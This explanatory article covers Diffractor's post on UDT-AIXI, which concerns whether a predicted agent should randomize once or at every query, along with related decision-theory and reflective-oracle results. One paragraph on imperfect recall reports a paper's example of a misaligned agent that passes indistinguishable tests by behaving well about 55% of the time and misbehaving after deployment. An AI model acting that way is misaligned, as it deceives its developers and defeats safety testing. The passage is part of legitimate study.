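# Diffractor's "Failures of UDT-AIXI, Part 1: Improper Randomizing" (2019)

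## What was the post trying to build?

*Failures of UDT-AIXI, Part 1: Improper Randomizing* is a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. Its author, who writes as Diffractor, had been trying to define an agent that combines AIXI's generality with the decision rule of updateless decision theory (UDT). AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could generate. UDT is a view about how an agent should choose, designed for situations in which someone else can predict the choice. Problems with the combined agent blocked attempts to prove good things about it, and Diffractor started a series of posts on what goes wrong. The first post is mainly about randomization. An environment that can consult the agent's policy may do so twice on the same point, and a policy that randomizes may then return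 two different answers.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as an ideal for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the formula AIXI uses to choose its actions. Each program q that could be the environment gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent keeps only the programs that, given its actions so far, would have output exactly the observations and rewards it has received. For each action it could take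 now, it uses the remaining programs and their weights to calculate the total reward it can expect up to some final step, assuming that it will choose as well as it can at every later step. It takes the action with the largest total.

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could run it. The environments it considers are all computable, so the agent is more powerful than anything it models, and it stands outside its world much as a player stands outside a video game. This matters when the agent has to deal with predictors, because no program in the mixture can work out in general what AIXI would do, and each observation depends only on the actions the agent has taken, not on what it would have done had it seen something else.

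Complaints of this kind about AIXI are common but were long informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state them precisely and prove that the failures occur, mostly for a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

### Updateless decision theory

Throwing out the programs that no longer fit the evidence is ordinary learning, but it can cost the agent money, as in a case Nesov (2009) described in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. (Nesov's own sums were $100 and $10,000.) The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

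Before the toss, an agent with a policy of paying expects ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and an agent with a policy of refusing expects nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses $10, so AIXI refuses. Once "tails" is in its record, each program in which the coin landed heads has printed the wrong observation and drops out of the sum, and paying brings no gain in any program that remains.

An agent that refuses to pay would have wanted, a minute earlier, to bind itself to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where the theory developed, presents UDT as a cure for this sort of conflict between an agent's earlier and later wishes. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, the ones it holds before taking any observation into account. It pays because it uses the observation only to look up which part of the policy applies,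 and not to disregard the branch where the coin landed heads.

The theory comes from Wei Dai. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) sketches a version in which the agent is a subroutine S and the world is a program that calls S. Choosing an output for S means choosing how every program that calls it will run. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code in which the agent's answer to a single input affects both what happens when Omega asks for the money and what Omega predicts if the coin lands the other way. Dai's treatment does not require Omega to predict perfectly. With the sums used here, if Omega predicts correctly with probability p whether the agent would pay or refuse, a payer expects 50p − 5 dollars and a refuser expects 50(1 − p) dollars, so paying has the higher expected value when p is above 0.55.

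Dai's first rule, now known as UDT1.0, picks an action for the situation at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it down formally. On receiving input X, the agent scores each possible output Y by

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world programs, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the agent's probability that E comes about if it answers X with Y. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it would work.

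In counterfactual mugging this is enough, because the agent has to decide in only one situation. It can fail when there are two. In LessWrong's example, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads, thinks its counterpart on tails will take the $20 with probability q, and treats that as independent of its own choice. The expected payoff is then 20q for taking the $20 and 10(1 − q) for taking the $10. If q is below one third, UDT1.0 takes the $10, and its counterpart, reasoning the same way, does too.

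Dai's repair, UDT1.1, scores whole policies. In McAllister's notation the agent considers each mapping f from inputs to outputs, computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

finds the best mapping before looking at the input at all, and then does whatever that mapping prescribes for the input it gets. In the coin example there are four mappings. "Always $20" earns $20, "always $10" earns $10, and the two mappings that treat heads and tails differently earn nothing. UDT1.1 takes the $20.

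UDT1.0 can succeed here with a convenient choice of M, such as one that makes the agent certain its counterpart will match it. But the coordination then comes from M, and the UDT1.0 rule doesn't require an agent to have such an M.

### The agent Diffractor had in mind

Each theory supplies something the other lacks. UDT judges policies by a prior, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Dai left the designer to decide which world programs the agent should care about and how much. AIXI includes all of them, weighted by length, but it has no way for the environment to respond to the agent's policy. Commenters on LessWrong had asked for a "UDT-AIXI" years before Diffractor's attempt, and one expected it to be straightforward to write up.

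Diffractor's setup starts from a set O of possible observations and a set A of possible actions. O* stands for the set of all finite strings of observations, and ΔA for the set of probability distributions over actions. A policy is then a function

π : O* → ΔA,

that is, a rule that assigns to every string of observations either an action or a lottery over actions. An environment has the type

O* × π → ΔO.

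The environment program takes the observations so far and the policy, and outputs a probability distribution over the next observation. At any point while running, it can query the policy by submitting an observation string and receiving an action. If the policy randomizes on that string, the action is sampled from the distribution π assigns to it. The string need not be one the agent has seen or will ever see.

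Counterfactual mugging is easy to write in this form. The environment flips a coin. On heads, it queries the policy on the string "tails, and Omega asks for $10", and gives the agent $100 if the answer is "pay". On tails, it shows the agent that same string, queries the policy on it, and deducts $10 if the answer is "pay". The program receives both Omega's prediction and the agent's actual action as answers to queries, because the type of an environment includes no separate channel for actions. Here, both are answers to the same query.

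An AIXI policy takes a history of observations and actions, a string in (O × A)*, while Diffractor's takes only observations. Nothing is lost by this, since an environment can report the agent's last action back to it as another observation. The change also allows cases that AIXI's format rules out. The agent may have no internal sense of which action it took, like a robot whose log has failed. Or it may learn what it would have done in a situation that never came about, for example if Omega announces on heads, "You would have refused."

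Dai's mysterious M almost disappears in this setup. To find out what happens under a given policy, one runs each environment, answers its queries from the policy, and averages the results using AIXI's weights. This approach has a limitation that the post does not discuss. Dai distinguished between the consequences a choice has through programs that call the agent's own algorithm and the wider class of consequences it has through programs that contain something logically equivalent to that algorithm. Queries capture only the first kind. If an environment computed the agent's choice without a query, its behaviour would stay fixed as one varied the policy, and the agent would treat the prediction as something its choice could not affect.

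An ordinary program cannot consult an uncomputable agent on its own, so Diffractor used reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

### Choosing a policy as a game

V(π) is the expected reward of a deterministic policy π, averaged over the whole mixture of environments, with every environment querying π. UDT1.1 recommends the policy with the highest V. Setting aside programs that never halt, Diffractor treats the search for this policy as a game with one player for each observation string. Each player chooses only what the agent does on seeing that player's string. Together, the players' choices form a complete deterministic policy π, and every player receives the same payoff, V(π).

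Suppose there are two possible observations and strings have length at most two. Then there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 strings, and so 7 players. With two actions each, they have 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. The real game has no limit on string length, so it has infinitely many players. Even with a limit, the number of policies soon becomes too large to check one by one.

The post uses the game to introduce the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating alone. The best deterministic policy, π*, is always a Nash equilibrium. If any one player changes its move, the result is another deterministic policy, π′, which differs from π* on a single string. Since π* is the best deterministic policy, V(π′) is no higher than V(π*). The deviating player's payoff is V, so that player gains nothing.

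A Nash equilibrium is not always the best policy, because it only rules out improvements from changing one move at a time, and changing several moves together might still do better. The stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation, is an example. Diffractor mentions a version in which the members of a large group share their rabbits equally, but two players are enough to show the problem. One player decides what the agent does after seeing heads, the other decides what it does after seeing tails, and both receive the amount in the table.

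| | Tails player hunts stag | Tails player hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads player hunts stag** | 4 | 1 |
| **Heads player hunts rabbit** | 1 | 2 |

If both players hunt stag, a switch by either one lowers the payoff from 4 to 1, so this is an equilibrium, and it is also the best policy. If both hunt rabbit, a switch by either one lowers the payoff from 2 to 1, so this is an equilibrium too, at half the reward. The players have no conflict of interest, since they are all the same agent. But an agent that chooses each move separately, taking the other moves as given, can still get stuck on rabbit, which is the same weakness UDT1.0 has. Adding players makes rabbit harder to escape. If ten players must all hunt stag to catch it, and every mixture of stag and rabbit pays 1, then starting from all rabbit, switching even nine players to stag lowers the payoff.

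Diffractor grants that the stag hunt looks simple to resolve, since it is obvious which equilibrium to aim for. The post's harder example is a game based on MAX-3-SAT, a computer science problem. An instance has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to choose values that make as many clauses true as possible. Diffractor imagines that Omega simulates many versions of the agent, shows each a different observation string, some short and some very long, and lets each set the value of one variable. The strings are incompatible, so no version's history continues another's, and no version can see what the others chose.

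A toy instance shows how such a game goes wrong. Take three variables x, y and z, and four clauses:

- x or y or z
- not-x or y or z
- x or not-y or z
- x or y or not-z

Suppose the shared payoff is the number of true clauses. If all three versions choose "false", the first clause fails and the other three hold, so the payoff is 3. If one version switches to "true", the first clause holds but the clause that negates that version's variable fails, so the payoff is still 3. No version can raise the payoff by switching alone, so "all false" is an equilibrium, even though all four clauses would hold if any two versions switched together.

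With three variables, one can check all eight cases by hand, but no known method finds the best assignment for thousands of variables in reasonable time for every instance. Unlike in the stag hunt, the best outcome here is not obvious. Each version of the agent would have to solve the entire puzzle separately and reach the same solution as the others, even when several are equally good. UDT1.1 handles this by definition, since the agent picks the best policy at the outset, but it doesn't provide a way to find that policy. Turning the choice of a policy into a game therefore replaces one hard problem with another, which game theorists call equilibrium selection and which Diffractor leaves unsolved in the post.

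Diffractor also left out the algorithm itself. A reader complained in the comments that the post never spelled out AIXI, UDT or "the policy", and asked where to find the algorithm mentioned in its opening sentence. Diffractor replied that it was unpublished because too many things were wrong with it, adding, "I can't even show it has any nice properties in particular." On reflection, Diffractor thought it would probably be worth posting anyway, to give later posts about its faults a well-specified target.

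## Why does it matter whether the agent randomizes once or at every query?

In Diffractor's first setup, the agent draws a fresh action at every query. This does not fit with treating policy choice as a search for a Nash equilibrium among deterministic policies, and a very small game shows why.

### The matching game

The game lasts one turn. The environment queries the policy twice on the same observation string and gives a reward of 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and the policy answers a with probability p. If each query draws a fresh action (sampling per query), both answers are a with probability p² and both are b with probability (1 − p)². The expected reward is

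p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Always answering *a* earns 1, and so does always answering *b*. A policy that randomizes separately at each query earns 0.82 on average if it answers *a* nine times in ten, and 0.5 if it answers *a* half the time. More queries lower both averages. If ten answers all have to match, the even mixture succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

In standard game theory, mixing two equally good strategies doesn't lower the expected payoff, because the mixture earns the average of their payoffs. Here both deterministic policies earn 1, so a mixture of them should also earn 1, but a policy that randomizes at every query earns 1 − 2p(1 − p). The loss of 2p(1 − p) is the probability that its answers differ. A deterministic policy always answers the same query the same way, so a game whose cells are deterministic policies doesn't include this outcome.

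Diffractor's remedy is to draw one deterministic policy at random and use it to answer every query. The answers then always match, and the reward is 1 whatever p is.

The two methods give the same expected payoff in many familiar problems. In counterfactual mugging, the environment makes only one query in each branch, so an agent that pays with probability p expects 45p dollars either way. Newcomb's problem involves two queries, one for the prediction and one for the choice. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box and leave another containing $1,000. The methods still agree because the payoff is the sum of an amount that depends on the prediction and an amount that depends on the choice, and the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. The methods can differ only if the outcome depends on a combination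 of answers to the same query, as in the matching game.

### Mixed and behavioural strategies

Game theorists have long distinguished these two ways of randomizing. Sampling once is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over complete deterministic strategies, so all the randomizing happens before play begins. A behavioural strategy uses a separate lottery at each decision point. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) considers players who may meet the same decision point twice without knowing it, and assumes that the lottery runs afresh on each visit. Sampling at every query is a behavioural strategy in this sense.

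Usually it makes no difference whether the agent randomizes once or at every query. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and vice versa. Perfect recall means that a player remembers which decision points it has passed through and what it did at each. For example, suppose a mixed strategy plays "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability. A player with perfect recall can reproduce this by tossing a coin to choose its first move and then repeating that move at the second.

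A repeated identical query breaks the condition of Kuhn's theorem. The policy receives only the observation string, which is the same both times, so its input doesn't show whether there was an earlier query or how it answered. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, meaning that a single path of play contains two decision points the player can't tell apart. In the matching game, Kuhn's equivalence then fails in both directions. Sampling once with probability ½ for each answer gives two a's half the time and two b's the other half. To reproduce that, a behavioural strategy that answers a with probability p at each query would need p² = ½ and (1 − p)² = ½, and no p satisfies both. Conversely, no mixed strategy can reproduce the mismatches that come from sampling at every query.

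The environment could restore perfect recall by adding a note to the string, such as "second query, you answered a the first time". But it would then be querying the agent on a different string, which doesn't help predict what the agent does on the original one.

None of this requires a forgetful agent. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share its interests and follow the same simple instructions. The copies of an agent that a predictor consults are in much the same position.

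Sampling once also requires the agent to coordinate its choices across queries. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who tries to guess the side. The footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and the shot works only if the two choices agree. A player who always picks left is predictable, but if the player tosses a coin at each decision, the choices differ half the time. The game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. It has one in mixed strategies, where the footballer randomizes once between "left, left" and "right, right" with equal probability. Tewolde and colleagues leave such strategies out of their analysis because coordinating the two choices would amount to a form of memory.

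The footballer's two decision points are like two different observation strings. Diffractor's π gives a lottery for each string but does not specify how the draws for different strings are related. If the draws are independent, making them all in advance keeps repeated answers to one query consistent, but the footballer still spoils half the shots. To sample once in the general case, the agent needs a probability distribution over whole policies, which contains more information than π.

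### The absent-minded driver

Randomizing hurts the agent in the matching game but helps in the best-known example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. A driver is on a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either exit the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

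A driver who continues with probability p, drawn afresh at each exit, gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

If the driver randomizes at each exit, continuing with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p². Its derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. A driver who randomizes only once either leaves at the first exit or never leaves, so the expected payoff is p, which is at most 1. This driver can't get home, because that requires continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second.

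| Expected payoff | Best deterministic policy | Even mixture, sampled once | Even mixture, sampled per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Absent-minded driver** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The driver's problem is easy to write as an environment for UDT-AIXI. The environment queries the policy on the string "you are at an exit" and, if the answer is "continue", makes the same query again. An agent that samples once does worse here than one that samples at every query and chooses p well.

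Piccione and Rubinstein also reproduce a theorem of Isbell's, which shows that the advantage comes from absentmindedness. For a single decision maker without absentmindedness, some deterministic strategy always does at least as well as any behavioural one. In any problem with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomizing at each decision strictly better, such as 1 for an outcome that requires two different actions at the same decision point and 0 for every other outcome. A mixed strategy never beats the best deterministic strategy in a one-player problem, with or without absentmindedness, because its expected payoff is an average of the deterministic strategies' payoffs. Sampling once therefore makes randomizing safe but removes any benefit to a lone agent.

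*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives the same account in terms of polynomials. It shows that without absentmindedness, expected utility is a linear function (plus a constant) of the probabilities at any one decision point when the others stay fixed. Replacing the lottery at each decision point in turn with its best single action therefore never lowers expected utility. Repeated visits to a decision point introduce squares and higher powers, as in 4p − 3p², and the best value of p may then lie strictly between 0 and 1.

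*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a longer version of the driver's problem, in which continuing with probability c earns c³ + 10c²(1 − c). Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, but the best value of c, 20/27, earns about 1.83. The paper also covers environments that actually query an agent's policy. A developer tests an AI agent in simulations that the agent cannot distinguish from deployment, and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed, 1 for behaving well, and 0 if a test catches it. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, and there are at most two tests. If the second test also has probability 4/5, given that the agent has passed the first, then always behaving badly earns the agent 2 and always behaving well earns it 1. Behaving well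 about 55% of the time, with a fresh draw each time, earns it about 2.43. An agent that had to randomize once and then behave the same way every time could earn at most 2.

### Treating each query as a separate choice

Sampling per query can also leave the agent with no reason to change a bad policy in the matching game. This follows from Diffractor's example, although the post does not say so. Suppose the agent treats each query as a separate choice and takes its other answer as given. If the other answer is a with probability p, answering a matches with probability p and answering b matches with probability 1 − p. At p = ½ the two are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by changing one answer, and p = ½ is an equilibrium. But it is also the worst value of p, because the probability that the two answers match, p² + (1 − p)², is lowest there.

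Changing both answers together, by moving p from ½ to ½ + ε, would raise the reward from ½ to ½ + 2ε². An agent that considers one answer at a time finds no gain. The equilibrium therefore depends on splitting up the queries, as Diffractor's game does by assigning a separate player to the response to each observation string. A single player who controlled both answers would choose p = 0 or p = 1.

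This sort of trap is general. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study agents that consider deviating on one visit while holding their behaviour on all others fixed. They prove that the equilibria of these agents are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the expected-utility function, where no small permitted change in the probabilities raises utility to first order. These points include all maxima but also some minima, such as p = ½ in the matching game.

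Jessica Taylor reached a related result in 2016 while looking for a more direct way to compute what a UDT agent should do. In Taylor's "memoryless Cartesian environments", the agent sees only its current observation. Its policy assigns each observation a probability distribution over actions, and the agent samples from it again each time that observation occurs. The driver's problem fits this format, and so does counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

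Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every action it uses is at least as good as any other, given the agent's uncertainty about which state it is in and assuming that it follows the policy on all other visits. The agent weights each state that fits its observation by the expected number of visits to it. At p = 2/3, for example, the driver reaches the first exit once and the second 2/3 times on average, so the probability of being at the first is 3/5. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing has an expected payoff of 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two actions are equally good, so the policy is locally optimal.

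Taylor proved that every policy with the highest expected utility is locally optimal. If a policy uses an action that is worse than an alternative, it can be improved by shifting a little probability from the worse action to the better one. To first order, the change in expected utility is proportional to the gain from switching on a single visit, multiplied by the expected number of visits. Both factors are positive, so expected utility rises. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved much the same thing for their decision problems.

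The converse is false, because a locally optimal policy may not be the best one. Wei Dai gave a version of the driver's problem with payoffs of 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The best policy is always to continue. But a driver whose policy is always to leave would never get past the first exit, so they know they are there now. They also expect that if they continued, they would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. "Always leave" is therefore locally optimal.

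Algorithms that improve a policy by small steps can get stuck in the same way. Zheng and colleagues ran one on randomly generated decision problems, starting from 100 random points in each. On average, 71% to 88% of the runs reached the best policy, depending on the size of the problem, but on some problems only about 1% did.

One can dispute whether the driver should hold the other visit fixed. If the driver at an exit assumes instead that a new value of p will apply for the rest of the trip, the only value the driver would not want to change is 4/9, which earns about 1.19. The best plan, p = 2/3, then looks wrong as soon as the driver starts to carry it out, which Piccione and Rubinstein called a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning and when acting differ but do not conflict. On their view, a driver at one exit controls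 only what happens there.

### Does an agent act the same way in identical states?

Diffractor calls sampling once the "proper" method, on the grounds that an observer who doesn't know what a randomizing agent will do should still expect it to do the same thing whenever it is in the same state. Probabilities in a policy then express the observer's uncertainty about a fixed fact. This describes an ordinary program well, which gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. It also fits the case of a predictor that consults an exact copy of the agent.

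An agent with a physical source of random bits, by contrast, can receive the same observation string twice and act differently, because the bits have changed in between. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, think it is often plausible that an agent has such a device. Their results on when a causal reasoner can endorse the best policy assume that draws at different times are independent, and they show that the results need this assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were more doubtful. They replied to critics who found the deterministic version of their puzzle uninteresting that the availability of random elements was "not at all obvious".

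Much of the disagreement goes away if the random bits count as part of what the agent observes, which Diffractor's format allows. If the driver rolls a die at each exit, the deterministic policy "continue on 1 to 4, leave on 5 or 6" earns the full 4/3, because the policy gives a fixed answer to each string and the two visits usually involve different strings. In the matching game, the agent can ignore the die and earn 1. If it uses the die and the environment's two queries contain different rolls, its answers will sometimes fail to match, but they will differ because its observations differed.

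So an agent that samples once can still have useful randomness if the environment supplies it openly. But sampling once requires a fixed answer to each string, and the reflective oracles on which Diffractor built UDT-AIXI can answer the same question differently each time.

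## Can the agent be made to give one consistent answer?

Diffractor tries two ways of making repeated queries agree. One stores the answer to each query when the environment first makes that query. The other replaces the reflective oracle with one that draws all its answers together in advance. Diffractor reports that neither works in general, although the argument against the new oracle contains a mathematical error.

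### Why reflective oracles randomize

In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers questions a program may be unable to settle by itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. A call O(M, p) specifies a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules:

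- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer and may choose at random.

A version of the liar paradox shows why the oracle must be free to randomize. Let L be a program that calls O(L, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle returns 1 with probability q, so L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above ½, L would output 1 less than half the time, and the oracle would have to return 0 every time. If q were below ½, the oracle would have to return 1 every time. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q must be ½.

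Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls are independent, even for the same question. Two identical calls about L therefore return different answers half the time.

An agent that relies on the oracle inherits this randomness. In this design, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. A program E outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(u(1) − u(0)), and the agent does whatever O(E, ½) returns. If action 1 is better, E outputs 1 more than half the time, so the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and a predictor that runs the agent twice may see two different actions. In the matching game, an agent that answers 1 with probability q has u(1) = q and u(0) = 1 − q, so E outputs 1 with probability q. The oracle's rules allow q to be 0, 1 or ½, and q = ½ is the bad equilibrium described earlier.

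Diffractor quotes Abram Demski's complaint that reflective oracles are "annoyingly realist about probability". These oracles treat an agent as able to take different actions in the same information state.

### Storing each answer

A deterministic policy assigns an action to each of infinitely many observation strings, so the agent can't write one out in full before play begins. Diffractor's "obvious hack" is to draw actions only for the strings that the environment queries. The first time the environment queries a string, the agent draws a random action and caches it, then returns the same action for later queries on that string. Within a single run of the environment, this gives the same results as drawing a complete policy at the start, with independent draws for different strings.

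The trouble is that the agent gets its next observation without running the environment. AIXI's mixture contains programs that never halt, and waiting for one would stall the agent forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which defines an AIXI-like agent for worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, uses a reflective oracle instead. A binary search over p finds the point where the oracle's answer changes from 1 to 0, and the agent treats that point as the probability that the next bit is 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle may then put the point anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, so it can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

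The agent can observe an earlier answer without that answer being cached. In a two-turn matching game, for example, the environment first queries the policy on a string s and shows a green light for answer *a* or a red light for answer *b*. On turn 2, it queries s again and gives a reward of 1 if the new answer matches the light. Every deterministic policy gets 1, but a policy that randomizes evenly between *a* and *b* gets 0.5 on average if the cache disappears between turns.

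Diffractor can recover the cache if its size on turn t is always below f(t) bits, for some computable function f. The post does not spell out the procedure, but one way would be to rewrite the environment program so that it outputs its cache, padded to f(t) bits, along with its observation. The agent then draws the output one bit at a time, using the oracle to find the probability of each bit given the bits already drawn. For runs that halt, this gives an observation and a cache with the right joint probabilities, and the environment can start its next turn from that cache. The bound tells the agent how many bits to draw. Without it, the agent might never finish, because the oracle could fill in endless output for a run that never halts.

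Many environments satisfy such a bound. If a program has a computable limit on its running time each turn, it can write only a limited number of queries, which also limits the size of the cache. An agent that considered only these environments could use caching, but it would be less general than AIXI.

The method fails for an environment that may make infinitely many queries in one turn. Suppose that on turn 1 the environment tosses a coin. On tails, it outputs an observation and halts. On heads, it queries the policy on s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on without end, and outputs nothing. The oracle still supplies an observation, so turn 2 begins. If the coin landed heads, the policy has already answered on infinitely many strings, and the environment may query any of them again. A cache that stops after n answers leaves the answer on the next string to a fresh draw, and a complete cache would take forever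 to read. The agent can't exclude such environments, because it would have to know which programs halt, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that a reflective oracle cannot decide this. Diffractor did not yet know of a way to guarantee consistency here.

This case is odd because the environment never finished the turn in which it made the queries. Consistency with such a run may not matter, but these programs have positive weight in the mixture, so anyone proving something about UDT-AIXI would have to specify what reward the agent expects from them.

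### Drawing all the answers at once

Diffractor also considered a new kind of oracle, which answers every call from a single table T that assigns 0 or 1 to every program. The oracle draws T from a distribution D before anything runs, so identical calls always get the same answer. For each program M, the probability that T(M) = 0 must equal the probability that M outputs 0 when it uses a table drawn from D. This condition can be met even for a modified liar program L, which reads T(L) and outputs the opposite. If T(L) = 0 with probability 1/2, L also outputs 0 with probability 1/2.

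Since D appears on both sides of this requirement, the question is whether a fixed point exists. The usual tool is Kakutani's theorem, which concerns a map f from each point x in a set A to a set f(x) of points in A. A fixed point is an x that belongs to f(x). In the infinite-dimensional version that Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, uses, A is a subset of a locally convex topological vector space. A fixed point exists if

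- A is non-empty, convex and compact;
- every f(x) is non-empty, convex and compact;
- f has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to f(xₙ), then y belongs to f(x).

The original liar program is a simple example. Let A be the interval [0, 1] of possible values of q. The oracle's rules send q to {1} if q is below ½, to {0} if q is above ½, and to the whole interval if q = ½. The fixed point is ½. If the oracle could not randomize, the map would send ½ only to 0 or 1, and no fixed point would exist.

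The theorem requires a compact space. In a compact metric space, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. The real line is not compact, and the map from x to x + 1 has no fixed point there, even though it meets the theorem's other conditions.

Diffractor concluded that the theorem does not straightforwardly apply because the space of distributions over answer tables is not compact. Diffractor matched each table with a number in [0, 1] and stated that Δ([0, 1]), the set of distributions over that interval, is not compact "under any of the natural topologies". If only computable tables were allowed, distributions over the natural numbers would be enough, but Diffractor said the same about that space.

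Diffractor is right about the natural numbers. In a sequence of distributions, the first can be certain to give 1, the second certain to give 2, and so on. The probability of any particular number then falls to 0, so no probability distribution can be the limit.

For [0, 1], the claim is false under the weak topology, which probability theorists usually use. In this topology, distributions converge if the average of every continuous bounded function converges, so the distributions that are certain to give 1, ½, ⅓ and so on converge to the one that is certain to give 0. By Prokhorov's theorem, a family of distributions on a complete separable metric space has a compact closure exactly when, for every ε > 0, one compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under all of them. If the space itself is compact, as [0, 1] is, the whole space can serve as that set, so the space of distributions is compact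 too. Diffractor's claim does hold under total variation distance, which puts two distributions as far apart as possible if each is certain to give a different point, however close the points are, but the fixed-point argument doesn't need that topology.

Tables also don't need to be turned into numbers. Once the programs are in a list, a table is an infinite string of bits, and the set of such strings is compact. Fallenstein used this kind of space four years earlier. A distribution over infinite bit strings is a function P that gives, for each finite string x, the probability that the infinite string begins with x. It must satisfy P(empty string) = 1 and P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1). The functions that satisfy these equations form a closed subset of a product of copies of [0, 1]. The product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, so the subset is compact too.

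### Does a fixed point exist?

The other conditions of Kakutani's theorem still need checking, and programs that never halt need some care. Let h₁(M, D) be the probability that M halts and outputs 1 when it uses a table drawn from D, and let h₀(M, D) be the same for 0. The two sum to less than 1 if M may run forever. Suppose the oracle must match the probabilities of halting runs but may fill in the rest, as an ordinary reflective oracle does. Let F(D) be the set of distributions D′ that satisfy

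h₁(M, D) ≤ D′(T(M) = 1) ≤ 1 − h₀(M, D)

for every program M. The oracle exists if some D belongs to F(D).

F(D) is never empty. Since h₀ + h₁ is at most 1, some number always lies between the two limits. Choosing such a number for each program and drawing the table's entries independently with those probabilities gives a distribution in F(D). F(D) is also convex, because averaging two distributions that satisfy the inequalities gives another that satisfies them.

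To show that the graph is closed, suppose Dₙ converges to D, D′ₙ converges to D′, and each D′ₙ belongs to F(Dₙ). Within t steps, M can read only finitely many entries of the table, however its coin tosses fall, so the probability that it outputs 1 within t steps is a continuous function of the distribution. Under Dₙ this probability is at most D′ₙ(T(M) = 1), so in the limit it is at most D′(T(M) = 1) under D. This holds for every t, so h₁(M, D) is also at most D′(T(M) = 1). The same argument for output 0 gives the upper bound. D′ therefore belongs to F(D), so the graph is closed and each F(D) is compact. It follows that a fixed point exists, and for programs that always halt it meets Diffractor's requirement exactly.

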